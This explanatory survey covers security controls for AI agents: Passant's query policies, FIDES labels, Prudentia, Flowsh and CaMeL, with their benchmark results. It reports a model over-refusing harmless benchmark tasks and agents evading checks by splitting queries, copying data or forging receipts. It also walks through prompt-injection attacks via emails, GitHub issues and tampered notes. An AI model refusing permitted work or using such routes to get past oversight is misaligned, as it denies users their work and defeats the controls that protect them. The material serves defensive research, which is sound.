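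Other policies require data about different groups to be kept separate. Under the US Every Student Succeeds Act, schools have to report statistics separately for protected groups, so that an overall average does not hide a group that is doing badly. Summers, Mohammed and Wu express this as a condition that each result row draws on students of only one ethnicity. A label that marks student records as sensitive could not distinguish a lawful average over one ethnicity from an unlawful average over several, because both come from the same table.

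PGN can also handle Denning's name–salary problem, in which someone may see each of two lists but not the two joined. In a hospital example from Summers and Wu, a doctor may read customer profiles and health records, but may join them only where a consent record exists. The policy applies to the join, so the doctor can still read both separately.

### Checking a query while it runs

Databases could enforce all these rules by recording the full provenance of every result and inspecting it afterwards, but the records can become enormous. An older method, used by a system called Perm, repeats each result row once for every way the database derived it, so a total over a million receipts becomes a million rows.

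Passant instead changes the query so that it calculates only what the policy needs. Suppose an ordinary user asks for total spending in each category. To enforce the privacy rule:

1. Passant finds the policies that apply to the tables in the query.
2. It adds the owner of each receipt to the columns that the query reads.
3. While the database adds up the amounts in each category, it also counts the different owners.
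4. A filter removes any category with only one owner.
5. The query drops the extra count and returns the totals.

The database keeps a running count next to a running sum, rather than storing a list of the receipts behind each total. This adds little work because it is reading those rows anyway. The same method works for any quantity that a database can build up in parts, including sums, maximums and averages. If a condition combines columns from two tables in a way that can't be split into parts, such as the maximum of one column plus another, Passant uses a slower method for that part of the query.

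Because Passant works on the text of the query, it can run in front of many databases without changes to their internals. However, a query sent directly to the database would not contain the checks. An operator therefore still has to set an agent permission so that the agent's account can reach the database only through Passant.

### Fast checks, with one exception

Summers and Wu used TPC-H, a standard set of business queries for testing databases, to measure how much policies slow queries down. They chose a policy that never removed a row because they expected that kind to add the most time. Passant's main method added almost no time on average across five database engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. On Umbra, the queries ran faster with the policy than without it, which the researchers call surprising. In DAPLab's example, a query goes from 100 milliseconds to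 100.11.

In the detailed tests on DuckDB, the extra time stayed below 10% for every query except number 4. That query only checks whether a matching row exists, so a database can normally stop at the first match, but a policy about all the contributing rows forces it to find the rest.

The Perm method slowed two of the queries by between 2,000% and 75,000%, so a query that normally took one second would take between 21 seconds and twelve and a half minutes. A second method, which changes the database engine to record provenance as it runs, slowed two other queries by 300% to 700%. Provenance has mostly served auditors after the event because users would not accept such delays on every query to prevent an occasional violation.

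Passant also handled a million privacy policies in about the time it needed for one. This works when the policies share a template, such as "combine at least K people", with each user choosing K. Passant enforces the largest K, since any result that satisfies it satisfies the others. But one cautious user who asks for 1,000 sets the minimum for every result from that table, including results that contain none of that user's data. This problem is related to label creep. Summers and Wu recognise that users would prefer policies that apply only "if my data is used", but such policies can quickly become too hard to compute.

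### Language models as the checker

Summers and Wu compared Passant with asking a second language model, GPT-5.2, whether each query breaks a rule. They used a table of 1,000 items, each of which started in state A. An item could move from A to B, and from B either back to A or on to C, where it had to stay. They ran 1,000 updates, of which 30% were illegal. Both systems stopped every illegal update and allowed every legal one, but Passant was about 100 times faster.

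Language models did much worse on rules about the data behind a result. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 13 TPC-H queries with trivial policies, such as one requiring the average quantity to be less than 30. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.4 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. DAPLab tested two frontier models on the 50% meal limit, using five queries that obeyed it and five that broke it in each setting. The best accuracy was 50%, and GPT-5.5 got its score by rejecting every query.

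The models in these tests may understand the meal limit but have had too little information to apply it reliably. Ang and colleagues gave them the policy, the query and the first 100 rows of its result. DAPLab notes that its models also saw the results but not the path from each receipt to its expense. A human accountant with the same information would struggle too. A fairer test would give the model the receipts, although this would add cost and delay for a large table. When software can calculate a rule exactly, there is little reason to use a model's guess instead.

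### An answer split across two queries

Passant checks one query at a time, so an agent can get a forbidden result by splitting it across several queries. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel spending and then asks for the same total without one employee. If the totals are $12,400 and $11,900, that employee spent $500. Each query covers enough people to pass the privacy rule, and the agent does the subtraction outside the database. The hospital's consent rule has the same gap. A doctor's agent could fetch the profiles and the health records separately and match them in its own memory.

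A policy can also stop applying to data once they are copied. Suppose the agent copies its receipts to a temporary table and then creates expenses from the copy. The second query doesn't read the receipts table, so the meal limit doesn't apply to it. The grounding rule would cancel that query because it requires every expense to come directly from the receipts table, but it would also cancel a legitimate two-step calculation. Meta's labels follow data into new tables, whereas a PGN policy applies only to the tables its author named. DAPLab leaves rules that persist across several steps for future work. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the checks to an agent's individual tool calls, but rules over an agent's whole run need the kind of tracking described in the section on FIDES.

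Passant is also limited to monotonic SQL, which roughly means queries in which extra input never removes a result row. An auditor might well want to search for receipts that have no matching expense, but that query is not monotonic, because adding an expense can remove a receipt from the answer. The result depends on rows that are absent, and the polynomials have no subtraction to record an absence. *ProvSQL* (2025), another system for tracking provenance, handles such queries by adding a difference operation to the algebra. Summers and Wu cite earlier research showing that no single definition is best for every use, and they leave these queries for later, along with recursive queries and those that depend on row order. For now, an operator has to block such queries or let them run unchecked.

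### A real derivation from a false receipt

The grounding rule stops the agent from fabricating an expense record, which is the fourth failure mode, but it doesn't establish that the receipt is genuine. If the agent may write to the receipts table, it can insert a receipt for a Porsche with one query and deduct the car with the next. The second query would satisfy the grounding rule, since the expense does derive from a receipt. Denying the agent write access to receipts would prevent this, so the rule on data is of little use unless the agent's permissions are also restricted. Neither the rule nor the restriction would detect a forged receipt that the taxpayer uploaded.

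The rule as Summers and Wu write it also compares only the identifiers. An agent could take the identifier of a $12 taxi receipt and insert "Porsche, $90,000" next to it. That row derives from a receipt with the right identifier, and the receipt is not for a meal, so all three policies would let the superuser's agent file it. PGN can express further conditions on the item and the cost that would close this gap, but the administrator has to anticipate the need for them.

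A wrong category defeats the meal limit in a way that is harder to notice. If someone files the steak dinner under "client materials", the agent can deduct all of it. Written definitions of columns (see the section on the Cloudflare outage) can help people use categories consistently. Summers and Wu suggest that a policy could instead ask a language model whether a receipt is for a meal. The rest of the check would stay exact, but the model's answer could be wrong.

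The paper's printed example of such a policy contains a slip. It permits a deduction above 50% when the model answers "Y" to whether the receipt is for a meal, which is the reverse of the law. Passant would enforce this reversed rule on every query as reliably as the correct one. Exact enforcement moves the risk of error from the agent to the person who writes the policy, which is an improvement only if somebody reviews the policy more carefully than they could review each of the agent's queries.

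Data Flow Control also offers some protection against prompt injection. Summers, Mohammed and Wu propose marking every row written by a user or an agent as unsanitised until some procedure has cleared it. A policy then removes any result that draws on an uncleared row, so hostile text in a product description never reaches the model. This is information-flow control with a single integrity label, and it works only as well as the clearing procedure. The policy would also hide every ordinary product description that had not yet been cleared.

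### Agreement with the source

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word "grounded" in a different sense. Their paper, *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, proposes that databases check the output of language models that work inside a query. They developed their design goals with Rhode Island Hospital. In their example query, a model extracts lab results and medical history from each patient's records, summarises the history, and selects the patients who are likely to have sepsis.

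For extracted text, the database would check that the output appears word for word in the record. For a summary, a language model or a specialised fact-checking model would judge whether it agrees with the record. When an output fails, the database asks the model to try again, up to a limit the user sets. After that, it can drop the row, abort the query or continue. In the hospital example, the summary gets one more attempt, and the query then continues even if the second summary is wrong.

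The two kinds of grounding catch different errors. If an agent typed an expense from memory and it matched a real receipt, the expense would pass a test of agreement, but Data Flow Control would reject it. If a model read the right patient's record but wrote that the patient has diabetes when the record rules it out, a policy that compares patient identifiers would allow the summary because it was derived from the right record. A model that compared the summary with the record would have a good chance of noticing the error.

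Even the word-for-word test can pass an extract that misrepresents its source, because it checks only that the words match exactly. For example, the phrase "history of diabetes" appears in full in the sentence "The patient has no history of diabetes." Lee and colleagues propose that a language model also check whether the extracted text is relevant to the task, but a model can misjudge that too. Their paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often any of these judgements are wrong.

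The two proposals also differ in who attaches the rule. With semantic integrity constraints, the user writes the checks into the query. That suits a hospital analyst who wants to catch a model's mistakes, but an agent that writes its own queries could leave the checks out. Lee and colleagues suggest a shared store that would recommend constraints across an organisation. Passant adds an administrator's policies to every query it receives, whether or not the agent that wrote the query has been told about them.

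## Microsoft's FIDES and security labels inside an AI agent

Passant checks one database query at a time, so it can't stop an agent from reading confidential figures and emailing them later. To prevent that, software has to track everything the agent has read during a task. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, does this with labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES as a planner, the part of an agent that passes messages between the language model and its tools.

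### One label for everything the agent has read

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads its context, which is the conversation so far, and requests a tool call, such as reading the three latest emails. The planner runs the tool, adds the result to the context and gives the longer text back to the model. FIDES adds labels to this loop:

1. Each tool result arrives with an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it. For an email, the list contains the sender and the recipients.
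2. When the planner adds the result to the context, it updates the context's label. The context is trusted only if everything in it is trusted, and its permitted readers are the people who may read all of it.
3. The model requests another tool call. The request takes the context's label, because anything in the context could have influenced it.
4. The planner compares the labels with the policy for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the planner blocks it and tells the model, which can then try something else.
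5. If the call goes ahead, its result takes on the labels of the request and of any data that the tool read.

The second step applies Denning's rule, treating a shorter list of readers as a more restrictive label. Reader lists combine by intersection, as Meta's lists of purposes do. The model has no part in setting the labels. An injected instruction may cause the model to request a payment, but the email containing the instruction has already made the context untrusted, so the request fails the check.

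### Trusted context or permitted readers

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may make the call only if its context is trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

The permitted-flow policy limits the damage an injected instruction can do. The instruction can still cause the agent to send a message, but the data can reach only people who were already allowed to see them.

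For many tools that send data, FIDES requires only one of the two conditions. This arrangement is an example of robust declassification, which means that a user can cause a disclosure but an attacker can't. In a trusted context, the agent may send data to someone who isn't on the list, because Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended it. In an untrusted context, it must keep to the list. In their experiments, the tools had these requirements:

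| Tool | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Send an email, create a calendar event, post to a channel | Either condition |
| Send money, delete an email, change a password | Trusted context |
| Add people to an existing calendar event | Both conditions |

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 post from the same research group, gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

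{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco isn't in that set, so the agent isn't allowed to send him a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. The planner doesn't examine the text of the reply, so it would also stop a reply to Marco that said only "I'll get back to you next week", and even a reply to Priya, who isn't in {Alex} either.

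Robust declassification could undo this protection. Both emails come from colleagues, so if the company labels internal email as trusted, the context stays trusted. A rule that requires either a trusted context or permitted readers would then let the sales figures go to Marco, even though Alex asked only for help with the inbox and never decided to share them with him. The sample policy for Teams channel messages in Microsoft's post works this way, allowing any message from a trusted context without checking whether the channel's members are permitted readers. To stop the reply reliably, the company would have to require that every recipient be a permitted reader, even when the context is trusted. Alex would then have to approve each message that deliberately shared something with a new person.

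### Hiding untrusted text from the model

Under these policies, a single email from outside makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task, and the agent can no longer send money or move a meeting. FIDES reduces this problem with a technique adapted from the programmer Simon Willison. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the user wants the three latest emails forwarded to a colleague, the model can request this using the variable's name, without reading the emails. The forwarded message contains untrusted text, but the context was still trusted when the model decided to send it.

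FIDES uses a separate, "quarantined" model with no tools to read and summarise the emails, and stores the summary in another variable. A hostile email can't make the agent call a tool, but it can make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary, which would still go to the colleague.

For some tasks, the agent's next step depends on what the untrusted text says. Suppose the user asks it to check the latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can handle this as follows:

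1. The planner stores the emails in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers "true" or "false" to the question of whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner reveals this answer to the main model.
4. If the answer is "true", the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants in a new variable.
5. The main model creates the event from that variable.

The main model has now seen something that came from untrusted text, but only one bit of it. FIDES can record this in the label, which ranks types of data by how much information they can carry:

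true/false ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then accept an untrusted "true" where it would refuse an untrusted sentence. This is reasonable for a calendar event, because a stranger who asks for a meeting can only make the agent do what the user already had in mind. It would be less reasonable for checking whether a manager had approved a payment, because one false answer would be enough for an attack to succeed.

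Variables can also carry harmful values into a permitted action. FIDES can check the label on each argument of a call, so an operator could allow untrusted text in a message but require a trusted recipient. In the experiments, however, the trusted-action policy did not check the labels on arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay an emailed invoice, a forged account number could pass through a variable into the payment, and the policy would allow the payment because the decision to pay came from the user. The section on CaMeL describes a system in which an interpreter tracks the origin of every such value.

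FIDES also does not block all of Denning's implicit flows. Someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the confidential data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking all such flows would prevent the agent from taking almost any publicly visible action after reading something confidential.

### No successful attacks, but fewer finished tasks

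Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 prompt-injection tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables reduced this to 21, about the same as an existing defence in which the model starts by discarding tools it won't need. With the policy checks on, no injections succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent with the same labels. The checks alone therefore stopped the attacks, and the variables were meant to let the agent finish more of its work.

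The count of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text. If attackers use a field that the company has labeled as trusted, the checks will let the resulting actions through. The researchers also didn't count injections that changed only the agent's words, such as one that made it praise a particular travel destination.

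The next table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed without an attack, using OpenAI's o1 model:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

On average, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 44%, and FIDES raised it back to 61%. The ordinary agent lost little on the travel tasks because they mostly use tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context.

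Some of these failures follow directly from the policy. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. The planner can't use labels alone to distinguish these tasks from an injection, because the user has asked the agent to obey untrusted text.

One banking task succeeded for a doubtful reason. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This complied with the policy, but most users would probably have wanted the agent to read the description first.

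### Counting approvals

These completion rates treat a blocked action as final, whereas most commercial agents ask a person to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were therefore unfair to labels. They compared a labelled agent that received no human help with an ordinary agent that, in practice, would have stopped for approval before every consequential action. The researchers propose a measure that takes approvals into account:

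TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks).

TCR stands for task completion rate. They also add up the approvals that an agent needs across all the tasks it completes.

Their agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before the model reveals a variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and which tools it will call next. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without approvals, FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia completed 59.1%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

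Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. No attack diverted it, while attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading untrusted text.

Prudentia avoids some approvals by having the user endorse data instead of actions. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can declare the email trustworthy once rather than approve ten tool calls. This is riskier, because endorsing the email also endorses any malicious instruction in it, even one the user overlooked. With separate approvals, the user would have a chance to notice the malicious action.

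The experiments counted approvals without asking real people, assuming that people approve harmless actions and reject attacks. Real users are less careful. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that users accept about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests might make people more attentive, but neither study tested this.

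### Prototypes in developers' tools

In 2026, Microsoft and GitHub built the labels into several tools for software developers. These connect to other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside services. MCP has no dedicated field for security labels, so Microsoft puts them in a general metadata field. A label can cover a whole tool result or one part of it, such as the text of a message. A server can also publish a policy for each tool in the same kind of field.

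| Prototype | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Labels the results it returns | Gives each result a single label, and only if the developer switches labels on |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent | Keeps a context label and checks calls to GitHub's server | Covers only some of that server's tools and no other MCP servers |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Adds labels, variables, a quarantined model and policy checks | Experimental |
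| Microsoft's open-source gateway | Adds labels and policies to MCP servers that lack them | Needs a description of the output, a labelling function and a policy for each tool |

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the Agent Framework version on 20 May. Microsoft's June documentation still listed that version as experimental. The Copilot CLI version is also experimental, and developers have to turn it on with a setting. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, were still running their tests on a purpose-built prototype that used the gateway for labels. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels to MCP. Until they are added, an application that doesn't recognise the labels a server attaches can ignore them, and they then have no effect.

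Microsoft's main example for GitHub is an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. A stranger opens an issue (a public request or bug report) that asks for information from a company's private repository. A developer's agent reads the issue, fetches the private material and posts it in a public comment. With labels, reading the issue marks the agent's context as untrusted, and fetching the private files marks it as private. The policy forbids an agent whose context has both labels from posting publicly.

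### Private repositories and trusted text

GitHub's server labels everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private repository as private and trusted. These labels are easy to assign because GitHub already records which repositories are private. But privacy settings determine who can read a repository, and they are only a rough guide to whether its contents are safe to act on.

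Suppose a customer sends a bug report that contains a hidden instruction, and an employee pastes it into an issue in the company's private repository. When an agent later reads the issue, the server labels it as trusted, so the agent may follow the instruction and take any action the policy allows in a trusted context. The pasted text has lost the "untrusted" label that would have prevented this. The opposite error is less dangerous but probably more common. If a company's own engineer writes the instructions for a task in a public repository, the agent has to treat them as untrusted.

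The confidentiality labels are coarse too. Microsoft's email example works because each email has its own list of readers. A policy with only "public" and "private" labels can't distinguish between two private repositories with different members, so it couldn't stop an agent from copying one's contents into the other.

Better labels would need a record of who wrote each piece of text, not just where it is stored. Email systems can sometimes verify a sender, but a document with twenty editors or a file an agent assembled from web pages is harder to label. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, because an attack the detector misses would then pass every later check.

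### When every word could affect every other

Even with correct labels, an agent that reads from many sources soon has a context that is labeled untrusted and has few permitted readers. Label creep in Meta's data warehouse has a similar cause, but a database query shows which tables it used. *Information Flow Control* (Storek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a language model, any input token (a word or part of a word) can influence any output token. FIDES therefore has to assume that every document in the context affected every sentence the model writes.

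Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose to keep only the labels of the documents that the answer needed. In one of their examples, a user asks for the population of New York City. A web search returns two results, one from a trusted source and one from an untrusted source, and either would answer the question. The software then does the following:

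1. It lets the model write an answer from both results.
2. It calculates how likely the model would have been to write that answer from the trusted result alone.
3. If the answer remains almost as likely, it discards the untrusted result and has the model write a new answer.
4. It returns the new answer with a trusted label.

The new answer's label is correct even if the calculation in the second step is wrong. If the software discards a document that mattered, the answer may get worse, but the discarded text can't have shaped its wording because the model no longer had that text. The choice of what to discard still depends on all the documents, so a small implicit flow of information remains.

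How much this helps depends on the task. In a test with pairs of news articles, a small Llama 2 model let the method find a less restrictive label in 57% of the cases where one existed, compared with 39% for a larger model. In a set of 40 agent conversations, the rate was over 85%. The method can't help when the answer depends on the untrusted document. The extra computation is modest with two labels, but it can grow exponentially with the number of documents if each has a different reader list.

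Storek and colleagues instead measure the influence of each passage. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, uses the model's internal derivatives to estimate how much small changes in a passage would change the output, then calculates an upper bound on the information that could have passed from the passage to the output. They used the proof checker Lean to verify a proof that the bound is "locally sound", so the guarantee applies to small changes to the text the model read.

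In their tests on injections and privacy leaks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows. When a small language model reviewed the flagged flows, the method matched or beat GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, at as little as 1/81 of the token cost. Someone still has to set a threshold for how much influence is too much, and an attack that stays below it will pass. Siddiqui's method requires another run of the model, but it keeps the discarded text away from the final answer instead of estimating how much that text mattered.

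### Labels on files and web pages

Labels that exist only in the context disappear when the conversation ends. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and puts it in a report three days later. Unless the memory stores the label along with the forecast, the agent in the later session has no record that the figures were confidential.

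Cai and colleagues built an auditing program, NeuroTaint, that reconstructs such flows from an agent's logs. It looks for passages with similar meaning and tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without a suspect input. On 400 scenarios the researchers wrote themselves, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for a checker they modelled on FIDES.

This comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents attacks. The checker looked for known paths between tools and missed a case in which a poisoned search result made the agent send its findings to an attacker's website. FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it would label that search result as untrusted, and its permitted-flow policy could then block the transmission without tracing its cause. NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it can identify the poisoned result but can't stop the data from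 leaving.

Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, which extends the FIDES approach to the command line, where an agent can run programs whose effects are hard to predict. While a command runs, Flowsh records which files the command opens and which websites it contacts, and combines their labels with the agent's own. Flowsh holds back file changes until it has checked them, and checks each network request before sending it. The labels stay attached to the files, so a later session can read the labels too.

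The researchers compared Flowsh with a lax sandbox, which lets commands do anything, so a person must approve every action that might be unsafe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh reduced approvals per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2, while the completion rate fell from 96% to 88%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, approvals per completed task fell from 9.7 to 0.4 and the completion rate from 78% to 68%. Each command took roughly half a second to a second with Flowsh, compared with less than a tenth of a second in the sandbox.

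When nobody was available to approve anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the agent. Under the same condition, it completed all 24 runs of office tasks in which the data were entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted data with confidential data. Much everyday office work combines the two, because it involves using internal documents to answer outsiders.

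*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and Trampert, 2026) uses security labels in agents that operate a web browser. It checks the labels on individual parts of a page before the agent clicks, types or opens another page. It stopped every attack on 28 test websites that came with correct labels for every part of every page. Ordinary websites have no such labels, so someone, such as the site's owner, would have to supply them.

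### Harmful choices in a trusted context

All these systems mainly protect against attackers who write some of the data that an agent reads. A trusted label describes only where the agent's information came from, so an agent can still misunderstand its user, invent a fact or pursue a goal of its own even when all the data it has read is trusted. Costa and colleagues note that a model's mistakes can have consequences similar to an attack's, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude such errors from what Prudentia defends against.

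Kim and colleagues suggest a stricter policy for disclosures, which would remove the exception for trusted contexts. The agent would then need approval to send confidential data to anyone who isn't a permitted reader, even when no untrusted text has influenced it. This would catch the reply to Marco whatever the label on his email, as well as deliberate leaks by the model. They expect it to require more approvals for harmless work.

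Destructive actions are harder to cover because they don't have to send data to anyone. If Alex asked an agent to tidy an inbox that contained only trusted mail, and the agent decided to delete Priya's sales preview, the policy would allow the deletion because the context was trusted. To prevent it, Alex's company would have to deny the agent the delete tool or require approval for each use, and both are agent permissions.

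## CaMeL and the origin of every value

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. CaMeL keeps a separate record for every value the agent handles, instead of one label for everything the agent has read. It can catch the forged account number that FIDES's trusted-action policy would let into a payment.

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As in FIDES, a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text for a privileged model with tools, and returns its answers in hidden variables. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits the DeepMind researchers with finding a flaw in this design. If a user asks to send Bob a document and the quarantined model looks up his email address in a file, anyone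 who can edit the file can make the model return a different address. The privileged model then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

### One request, line by line

The example in the CaMeL paper is a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. His address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

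```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records the sources and permitted readers of each value. Suppose that Alice made the request, that Alice, Bob and a contractor called Dan can all read and edit the notes, and that only Alice and Bob may read the document. The records are then:

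| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The notes file | Alice, Bob, Dan |
| address | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Alice, Bob, Dan |
| title | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Alice, Bob, Dan |
| document | The company's file store, and the title used to find it | Alice, Bob |

Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities. They work more like labels than like Hardy's capabilities, because they describe the data and don't grant access to anything.

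Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function that examines the arguments and their records and then allows or denies the call. Reading a file is always allowed here. For the last line, suppose the company has two rules. The recipient rule requires a trusted address, such as one in Alice's contacts, and otherwise asks Alice to approve the message. The reader rule requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. The next table shows what happens if Dan tampers with the notes and Bob is in Alice's contacts:

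| Dan's change to the notes | Recipient rule | Reader rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes | Bob gets the document |
| An outsider's address in place of Bob's | Fails | Fails | CaMeL blocks the email |
| The title of a payroll file that only Alice may read | Passes | Fails | CaMeL blocks the email |
| The title of another document that Bob may read | Passes | Passes | Bob gets the wrong document |

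The dual-model pattern alone would have sent the email in all four cases.

### Writing the program blind

Suppose Alice also asks the agent to tell her team that Friday's meeting starts at noon. The text and the recipients both come from her request, so the interpreter can trust them and send the message whatever the notes contain. If the agent had a single label for its context and its model had read the notes, that message would need approval too. FIDES avoids this problem while the notes stay hidden in a variable, but not once its main model has to read them. CaMeL avoids it because its privileged model never reads the notes.

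In CaMeL, the model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that FIDES calls its planner again after each step, whereas CaMeL fixes every step and branch at the start. To write a program that picks a date out of a calendar entry, the model must anticipate how the calendar formats its entries. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the output format to every tool's description before CaMeL agents performed reasonably well.

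Even without any policies, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks solved because it writes the program in advance. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, the average drop across five models was 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points, which suggests that it shrinks as models get better at planning.

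### What CaMeL solved in 2025 and in later reruns

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Microsoft used for FIDES. Of its 97 user tasks, 40 involve office work, 21 Slack, 20 travel and 16 banking. AgentDojo automatically checks the agent's output and the final state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

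In the latest version of the 2025 paper, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

Later researchers got much lower completion rates when they enforced policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, and Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, reran it on the Slack tasks. These are the shares of tasks that CaMeL completed without an attack:

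| Rerun | Model | Without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 29% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Slack | GPT-5.4 | 81% | 24% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, on the full benchmark, an adapted version of CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks and none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

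The reruns used different models and sometimes only one part of the benchmark, so they don't refute the 77%. They also treated a blocked call as final, as Microsoft's first tests of FIDES did. Even so, a company that enforced similar policies without a person to approve blocked calls should expect results closer to the reruns than to the 2025 figure.

### When the attacks fail without a defence

Zhou and colleagues also attacked CaMeL and their own system, Elba, with all 105 pairings of a Slack task and an injection. They ran the tests with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. No attack succeeded against either system, even with the policies off. CaMeL still separates its two models without policies. But Elba's protection comes from its policies, so the models themselves must have resisted most or all of these attacks.

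On the full benchmark, adapted for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. AgentDojo's standard attacks can therefore no longer show whether a defence adds anything to a strong recent model. The benchmark may also affect how models behave. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associates the simulated environment with attacks.

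A score of zero can also have different causes. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that 4.3% of attacks on banking tasks succeeded against an undefended DeepSeek model, which completed 86.6% of its work. A filter that removed tools in advance cut successful attacks to zero, but the agent then completed only 25% of its work. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairings of a user task with an attack, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. CaMeL's separation of the models generally defeats these attacks before any policy matters, so only the other 47 pairings test the policies.

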